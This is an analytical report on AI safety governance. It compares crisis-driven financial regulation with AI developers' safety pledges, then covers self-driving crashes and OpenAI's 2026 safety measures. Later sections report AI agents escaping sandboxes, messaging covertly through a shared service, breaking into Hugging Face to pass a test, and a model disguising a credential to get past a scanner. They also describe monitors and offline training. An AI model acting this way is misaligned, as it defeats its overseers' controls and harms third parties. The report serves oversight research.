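Chernobyl and the ozone hole met most of these conditions. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad. Covid-19 spread worldwide, but its origin was disputed and rivalry between the United States and China hindered cooperation. Countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States and with no one empowered to enforce it. AI would currently fall short on several of the conditions, because no body comparable to the IAEA exists and investigators may struggle to establish why a model acted as it did.

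The comparison's four cases were chosen because they were well documented, clearly bounded in time and often mentioned in debates about AI, and had led to different amounts of cooperation. Including different outcomes is better than studying only successes, but four cases can't separate the effects of five conditions, which can combine in 32 ways even if each is simply present or absent. A researcher who already knows that a treaty was signed may also be quicker to conclude that interests were aligned, and it is hard to think of a treaty that governments signed against their interests. The comparison is meant only as a rough guide.

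No new binding international agreement followed Fukushima, even though the IAEA existed, the cause was clear and engineers knew how to protect backup power. Most of the harm stayed in Japan, which fits the conditions, but the outcome could also be explained more simply, since governments had already made the easy agreements in 1986. Counting only new treaties also misses many of the changes that follow disasters. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments revised the existing, legally binding international health rules, and the response to Three Mile Island gave nuclear operators the model for their worldwide association.

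Governments sometimes make agreements without a disaster to prompt them. They signed treaties on Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967, before a disaster had happened in either place.

### Romano and Coffee on crisis laws

Law professors Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia agree that major financial reform tends to follow crises, but they draw opposite lessons from this.

Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, argues that legislators act fastest when they know least. Politicians seeking re-election have to be seen doing something, even before anyone understands what went wrong. Congress therefore adopts ready-made proposals, often meant for other problems, or leaves the details to agencies, which can take the blame if the law fails. Mistakes last because repealing a law requires both chambers and usually the president to agree.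 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at large companies, and took eight years to exempt the smallest firms from one of its most expensive requirements.

Romano proposes that a law passed in a crisis expire after five or six years unless Congress votes to renew it. The law would state in advance how to judge its success, independent experts would review it, and Congress would have to vote on their recommendation by a deadline. Regulators could also grant exemptions and test different rules on a small scale.

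Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, considers too little regulation the greater danger. Banks usually win because they are few, rich and well organised, while investors are numerous and scattered. A crisis briefly reverses this by giving ambitious politicians a reason to organise the public. Once the anger passes, agencies soften the rules, enforcement weakens and Congress begins to repeal parts of the law. Coffee calls this pattern the *regulatory sine curve*. On his account, reform becomes impossible if legislators wait for calm and better information.

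Coffee accepts that hurried laws contain errors, but thinks industry gets them corrected soon enough that the laws don't need an expiry date. Romano replies that this contradicts his claim that banks have captured the agencies, because captured agencies would not reliably fix bad rules. She also points out that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers lobby hard in quiet times too, and that businesses often disagree among themselves. Her first objection is weaker than it sounds, because an agency under steady pressure from industry could remove both the bad rules and the good ones.

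Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested part of her theory on 25 important US banking laws from 1927 to 2010. Ten of the laws passed during a crisis or in the two years after one, though those years made up a quarter of the period. These laws also contained more regulation and were followed by more new rules, but one of the three crises had much less effect than the others. With so few crises, the results show an association but can't prove a cause. The other 15 laws passed in ordinary times, and some of them loosened regulation. Romano adds that more regulation after a crisis is not necessarily bad policy.

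### Financial reform after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, gives each side some support. The act ran to 848 pages, against 37 for the main banking law of 1933, and instructed agencies to write about 400 rules. After a year the agencies had missed 104 deadlines. The act did nothing to resolve the future of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies at the centre of the crisis. Romano sees this as an example of legislating in the dark. The New Republic's *A Wasted Crisis?* reports that three political scientists drew the opposite conclusion, that Congress did too little.

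Later events look more like Coffee's curve. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) records that regulators never adopted the rules on bankers' bonuses that the act had called for, and that they relaxed limits on banks' trading with their own money. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision, from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thought the first figure was probably too low and the second might be too high.

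Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that weaker rules and less assertive supervision after 2018 had contributed. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold more assets that it could sell quickly. Romano's supporters can point out that the bank lost money on safe government-backed bonds when interest rates rose, while Dodd-Frank was a response to a crisis in risky mortgages and the official stress test for 2022 assumed falling rates. The failure is therefore consistent with both the erosion of the rules and the view that the law was aimed at the previous disaster.

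Most of the act stayed on the books, but agencies and Congress weakened it. This partly reconciles the two theories, since Romano measures whether a law remains in place and Coffee looks at how strictly it is applied. Large banks may want some rules to stay. Romano quotes the head of Goldman Sachs describing regulation as "a bit of a moat" that kept new competitors out.

Coffee also notes that the banking laws of the 1930s lasted half a century, while Dodd-Frank was being cut back within a few years. He thinks this is partly because the public in the 1930s could picture the villains, whereas the risk that one bank's failure will topple others is abstract, and preventing it makes loans harder to get. If he is right, a law against AI-generated abuse images should last longer than one meant to prevent loss of control of advanced AI. Reform in the European Union was slower but less often reversed,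 which he attributes to no single party being able to capture the whole system.

Another possible explanation is that the drug laws require a licence, which leads companies to press the regulator to act. Since 1962 a company has been unable to sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so delay by the agency keeps the product off the market. Dodd-Frank left agencies hundreds of rules to write, and banks carried on as before whenever the agencies delayed, so the banks had reason to press for delay.

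### What expiry dates do

A law with an expiry date lapses if there is deadlock over renewing it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until it is repealed. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president are each as likely to want a law kept as scrapped, independently of one another, and that all three must agree to pass anything. The law would then have an 87.5 per cent chance of surviving a repeal attempt, but only a 12.5 per cent chance of surviving if it had to be renewed.

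Some American laws with expiry dates have been renewed, and others have lapsed. Most states adopted expiry dates for some of their agencies in the late 1970s, and Romano cites reviews which found that this improved how agencies worked, though no major agency was abolished. The FDA's power to charge fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time because the agency needs the money and companies want quick decisions. But the federal ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 after several mass shootings, lapsed in 2004. In March of that year, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to another gun bill, but then rejected the whole bill. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force until Congress changes it would provide the same information without the risk of a lapse, but it would give legislators less reason to act on what they learned.

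## What AI developers promised before the incidents disclosed in July 2026

AI developers made many safety promises in the three years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A company can withdraw such a promise by publishing a new document, without the vote Congress needs to repeal a law. Most of the promises have a date and a stated size, so outsiders can at least try to check whether the company kept them.

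### The 20 per cent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the work four years and "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). This was a nearly pure case of early restraint, because OpenAI was giving up scarce computing power to prevent a harm it thought might be years away.

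The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with its work all said it never received close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other groups. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that the leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources.

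One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or almost nothing until the last year. The percentage applied to OpenAI's computing in 2023, so the pledge was much smaller than it sounded for a company growing fast. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing a year in July 2023 and its capacity then tripled every year. It would have 4,000 units over four years. Safety research would get 80 of them, or 2 per cent, if the pledge meant 20 per cent of the 2023 capacity each year, and 20 of them, or half a per cent, if it meant 5 per cent each year.

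In the summer of 2024, five senators asked OpenAI about the pledge, and what percentage it was devoting to safety research if not 20, in the *Letter to OpenAI* from the office of Senator Brian Schatz. OpenAI's chief strategy officer replied that the company would keep the pledge over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Chief executive Sam Altman then described the pledge as a commitment to safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

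The 2023 announcement partly supports Altman. In it, OpenAI called the new team its main bet and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing for research on controlling superintelligence, and described safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as additional. If a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice now counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI could meet the pledge without doing any more of the research the computing was meant for. The pledge is also separate from the computing overhead of about 20 per cent that OpenAI reported in August 2026 for monitoring its models.

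### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect the models' weights from theft, and to publish reports on what the models could do and where they failed.

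In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

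A zero meant that the researchers had found no published evidence of compliance, not necessarily that the company had broken its promise. Companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own. Apple had had only five months to comply. A high score is just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI was already testing its models before it signed. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments, and that it is unclear whether they changed any company's behavior. Unlike players in the collective-risk game, the signatories had no reliable way to see who was complying.

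Companies made more specific commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first and four more signed later. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this.

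Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025. The eight that hadn't included all three Chinese signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul text drew on them. The other nine of the twelve published their first framework after promising to, which is better evidence of changed behaviour than the White House scores. However, it shows only that they produced a document. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and names only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as having committed to outside reviews of compliance.

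### How a conditional commitment works

Most safety frameworks are made up of conditional commitments, in which the developer promises a stated response if a stated sign of danger appears. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force in 2025, is one of the clearest examples. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sets out the clauses of all twelve frameworks.

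Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to check whether a model needed a new round of full testing after a roughly fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of other improvements. Testers use a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, since a thief or a clever user might get around that training.

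If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to apply safeguards. For the weapons threshold, this meant protecting the weights against theft and showing that determined users were very unlikely to get dangerous help from the model. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company could use an equally protective temporary substitute. If it had no substitute, it had to withdraw the model and pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

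Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of the company's thresholds, it requires a *safety case*, a written, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable.

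Writing all this down beforehand helps because keeping a promise looks much more expensive once it is due. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its next model will reach a threshold, and that a pause would then cost $500 million. The expected cost is $50 million when the company makes the promise, but the full $500 million if the model reaches the threshold. By then the launch date is close and customers are waiting, so managers are under the same sort of pressure as managers were before Challenger's last flight. With a written condition, staff who want to stop need only show that the model has met it, not that the model will cause a disaster.

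This works only if the company can't easily reinterpret or rewrite the condition, and it has the most to gain from doing so when the promise requires it to act. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. A threshold can also be too loose to matter. For example, xAI's condition for releasing a model is that the model lies less than half the time on a particular honesty test.

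*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. Low scores were to be expected, because established industries had decades to develop their practices. But lack of know-how explains only part of the gap, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The scores measure the companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less in practice.

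The frameworks were particularly weak on the kind of failure that happened in July 2026. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent, because most companies described research they hoped to do. Nine of the twelve scored zero for looking for risks nobody had yet thought of. Many of the firmest requirements also apply only before a model's release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

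### A threshold that took effect

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards that its policy required for the weapons threshold. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included tighter security for the weights and *classifiers*, separate AI systems that block conversations about making weapons. An early version of these classifiers had increased the computing needed to answer users by about 24 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High level in biology.

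These are the best examples of an early conditional commitment changing what a company did. Both companies accepted the filters' drawbacks before any known attack, on evidence they called inconclusive. They might have built the filters anyway, to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, but a company without a threshold could easily have justified waiting for stronger evidence. Nobody knows whether the safeguards have stopped an attack.

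The same episode shows how a company can change a standard just before having to meet it. About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security requirement so that it no longer had to protect the weights against certain sophisticated insiders. The company may have been right that it could not yet defend against such people. But someone who knew only that Anthropic had met its standard would not have known that the company had just made the standard easier to meet.

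### Clauses that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to lower its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

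Other frameworks make similar allowances. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues did not find this provision in version 2.0. Meta's most serious threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Even Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones already posed so much risk that Anthropic would add little to it.

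These clauses have a reasonable justification. If a rival already sells a model that helps people write malicious software, withholding an equally capable one protects few people and loses customers to the less careful company. But the clauses also make each developer's promise depend on the others'. A developer with four rivals, each with a 20 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards in a given year, has a 59 per cent chance of being free to lower its own standards that year. If it does, the others can justify lowering theirs in the same way.

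Some revisions weakened commitments in ways that had little to do with rivals. xAI promised in February 2025 to have outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped this promise and changed "would" to "may" in many statements about what it would do. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold for AI that doubled the pace of AI research with one for AI that substantially accelerated it. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but they acknowledge that either company's internal practice may have stayed the same or improved. DeepMind's new version was also stronger in places, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending some requirements from public releases to large-scale use inside the company.

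### Anthropic's 2026 policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, which no longer committed it to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old pledge, the company promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of planned safety work. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

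Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Its other reasons were that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

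Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the reports but worried that without fixed thresholds danger might build up gradually without setting off an alarm. The condition may also never be met. When several developers are within a few months of each other, each can honestly deny having a significant lead, so none has to stop. The old pledge was meant for situations in which rivals would carry on.

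On the other hand, a promise that a company would break under pressure falsely reassures the public. Anthropic never announced a training pause under the old clause, so there is no way to know whether it would have kept that promise. In a later revision of their paper, Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's extensive public explanation with the unexplained changes elsewhere. The explanation makes the change easier to judge, but it doesn't restore the limit that the old clause placed on the company.

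### The record by July 2026

A promise changed behaviour if the company did something costly that it would probably not have done otherwise. On that test, the main promises fared as follows:

| Promise | Made | What it would cost | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of secured computing for controlling superintelligence | July 2023 | Up to a fifth of its 2023 computing for four years | The team reportedly got far less and closed in 2024 | Lapsed for the team; nobody can check the company-wide version |
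| White House commitments | From July 2023 | No stated amount | Published evidence for about half of the items | Cannot be assessed |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | From May 2024 | Some staff time | 12 of 20 published, 9 for the first time | Changed behaviour at 9; not kept by 8 |
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards at the weapons threshold | 2023, later revised | Filters, security work, lost convenience | Applied in May 2025 | Changed behaviour |
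| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are inadequate | 2023 | Possibly all frontier training | No announced use; removed in February 2026 | Lapsed |

Companies were more likely to keep a promise if it required fewer resources, or if it specified an action and when to take it. OpenAI's computing pledge specified a percentage but not a yearly schedule, so managers could postpone the spending at every quarterly meeting without ever deciding to break the pledge.

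### Uber after its fatal crash

AI developers faced their first deaths on public roads with self-driving cars, and the companies' responses can be followed over a longer period. On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street near Phoenix. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. A few months earlier it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one, and the operator in this car was looking at her phone.

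Five days before the crash, a manager, Robbie Miller, emailed executives to warn that the cars were having too many accidents and advised going back to two people in each car. Uber did so only after the crash. It stopped road tests for nine months, then resumed them at low speed in Pittsburgh with the emergency braking turned back on. It also set up a *safety management system*, a method borrowed from aviation in which named people are responsible for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work.

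Many of these stronger late measures restored precautions that Uber had removed or switched off. No further deaths followed, but the company drove far fewer miles than before and sold its self-driving business in December 2020, so its record can't show whether the new system made the cars safer.

### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023, Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, received permission to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. Waymo had worked on the technology since 2009 and was adding cities slowly, while Cruise was preparing to enter many at once. A week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and California's vehicle regulator asked the company to halve its fleet.

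On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. California suspended its permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive, dismissed about a quarter of its staff and appointed a chief safety officer. In December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

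Waymo carried on expanding. A study by its own researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. It found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries, though the plausible range for the second figure was 39 to 99 per cent. The distance was too short to compare deaths, because human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash over those miles at the average American rate.

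Cruise also had good safety figures, so Waymo's figures alone don't show that its patience led to its success. In September 2023 Cruise reported that over its first million driverless miles its cars had been in 65 per cent fewer collisions than human taxi drivers in comparable conditions. The Waymo and Cruise studies used different benchmarks, and neither was fully independent. Waymo also had more experience and a richer parent company, and it may have expanded slowly because its technology was expensive, as well as for safety. The comparison might look different if the pedestrian had landed in front of a Waymo car. Cruise's lack of openness with regulators, which injury rates don't measure, probably did as much as the crash itself to end its business.

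### The over-flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version praised almost anything people told it, including obviously bad ideas, and some users reported that it encouraged them to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI could act so fast because the model ran on its own computers. This was the kind of easily corrected error that Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer. Acting before the release would have been even easier, and some of OpenAI's expert testers had said by then that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. OpenAI had also given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings when training the update, which probably rewarded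 the model for telling people what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI promised to test for excessive flattery and to let such problems block a release even when other measurements looked good. In August it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to less than 6 per cent with its successor, GPT-5, on a test that OpenAI ran itself and that was designed to provoke them. But so many users complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

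## What AI developers did after the incidents disclosed in July 2026

OpenAI's pause on internal use of its long-running model, and the closer monitoring that followed, did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had not applied these precautions to the kind of work that led to the breach.

### OpenAI's safeguards before the breach

The paused model had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI describes two of the model's failures. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the public instructions for the task said to submit them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when blocked, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its restrictions and then submitted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model disguised the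 credential and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

Before restoring staff access, OpenAI turned such failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that could pause a session. The monitor checked the whole sequence of actions because each step could seem harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after staff regained access. The evidence is thin and comes from OpenAI itself, but these measures seem to have worked where OpenAI applied them.

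OpenAI was also monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It thought this was its riskiest work. Its monitors did not run on ExploitGym, the very hard test of hacking ability that led to the breach, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

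The test also lacked the filters and standing instructions that restrain OpenAI's public products, because a company can't find out how well a model hacks if a filter stops it from trying. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal setup made its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Unlike a filter, monitoring doesn't stop a model from attempting the task, so OpenAI could have monitored these tests without spoiling them.

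OpenAI says the monitoring it had in late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the breach, so the version it had in July might have missed more.

### The breach and the missed warnings

During the July tests, agents got out of their isolated environment, communicated without permission and reached the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated separately, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

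The agents were mostly looking for ways to pass the test. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents kept working for days after finding an answer, to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Some other agents declined to join in and wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

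OpenAI had several chances to catch this sooner. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such activity late that month. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared internal service and it stopped working. Security staff closed one weakness, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, but the people in charge did not realise that agents had been using the service to exchange messages. An alert exposed the agents on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access.

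On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. The same day, it published its account of the long-running model and claimed that limited, monitored use had let it fix problems in time. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI closely monitored its use of the long-running model but hardly monitored the agents linked to the attack.

The events of May and early July contained much of the information OpenAI needed, and nobody outside the company had yet suffered serious harm. The foam damage to the shuttle Atlantis was a similar early warning. The breach is therefore weak evidence that small early precautions fail, and stronger evidence that a company can choose the wrong activity to protect or fail to pass a warning to the people who can act on it.

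### Pauses and safeguards from July to November

OpenAI and Anthropic took these main steps between July and November 2026:

| Date | Step | Trigger | Size | Status at the start of December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI halts research work in which models run code or can reach the internet | Hugging Face breach | Not stated | Resumed in stages under new controls |
| By 18 August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Breach and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Over |
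| August | OpenAI puts its largest planned training run on hold | Breach and Astra's hacking ability | No length set in advance | Restarted on 28 August |
| August | OpenAI requires monitoring of all training and tests with tools for its stronger models | Breach and Astra's hacking ability | About 20% extra computing | In force |
| By 31 August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments and external hacking tests | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks; about 150 engineers reassigned | Stricter testing rules followed |
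| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| By 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal tests | One planned release | Successor released on 17 November |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases during training | More capable models and recent incidents | Not stated | Partly in use |
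| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it trains its most advanced models offline | July and September incidents | No end date | In force |
| 9 November | OpenAI introduces a central system for stopping AI work | Need to intervene faster | Stops research work within 35 seconds | In force |

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity for every small piece of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore carry on for about an hour. Stopping it within that time would have been fast enough in July, when the attack lasted for days, but may be too slow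 for an attack that takes only a few minutes.

Monitoring adds 20 per cent only to the computing used to run the monitored models, and OpenAI says the figure varies widely. If running those models took 30 per cent of the company's computing, monitoring would add 6 per cent to the total. OpenAI will not bill customers for it, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026).

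Safety cases are less developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because new abilities and behaviours appear at each level of capability, which makes safety harder to prove than in aviation or nuclear power. By late October, OpenAI had added large-scale attempts to break its own defences to the process. A safety case for the training stage would have covered July's tests, which the older frameworks largely missed.

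### Training without the internet

After the July breach, OpenAI built an "offline world" of saved web pages where models could practise browsing. It removed most of the connections they could use to reach the real internet but kept some for logging, measurement and authentication. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and had other AI agents attack the research environment to find weaknesses.

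The agents found flaws in almost all the remaining services that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. But they found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The company fixed the weaknesses, reported some to the software's makers, and restarted training on 1 October.

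A search like this could have been useful before July. It needed models that were good at hacking, which OpenAI already had, and a lot of computing power. It produced evidence about flaws nobody had yet exploited, so OpenAI did not have to wait for each one to cause an incident.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. He thought research teams would practically have to move into the buildings, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI took the less drastic step of isolating the models and giving them copies of websites. An OpenAI security engineer had also pointed out that the training environments are hard to seal off because thousands of researchers build and change them.

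Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' internet access two weeks before the October announcement, so OpenAI was not entirely alone. This weakens the argument that a company that isolates its models must fall behind its rivals.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", without explaining what would count. Outsiders will have trouble telling whether the company lifts the restriction because the danger has fallen or because keeping it has become inconvenient. A published condition, such as a number of months in which outside attackers fail to get past the safeguards, would make that easier to judge.

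### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. It acted before the model reached customers. It also sacrificed more than it would have by adding a monitor, because it gave up a finished product while competitors kept selling theirs.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new version, depending on when in October the shelved model would have come out. The delay made them safer only if GPT-6.2 Astra keeps to its limits better than the shelved model did. Publishing both models' results on the same tests would show whether it does.

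### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Yet on 19 August Constantin reported that the company saw no need to slow down. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments and external hacking tests. It also reassigned 150 engineers, which is a clearer measure of its effort than the several weeks of paused training, because a company can do more of one kind of training while another is paused.

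In November Anthropic reported stricter rules for testing, including a temporary halt to some tests that gave models internet access. It also told Axios that it had delayed a stage of *pre-training*, the first part of training, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of text. OpenAI's two-week pause, by contrast, covered only reinforcement learning.

The responses of the other large developers are harder to measure. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Google, whose systems had also misbehaved, limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September. But developers also stagger releases to manage demand, so limited access alone doesn't show that Google was responding to an incident.

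### Calls to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these proposals on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. AI company employees also wrote a letter calling for a slowdown.

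Amodei's proposal is consistent with a change Anthropic had made seven months earlier, when it removed its promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic promised the part of the proposal that was least burdensome for it, which can be useful whatever its rivals do, and made the slowdown depend on an agreement that did not yet exist.

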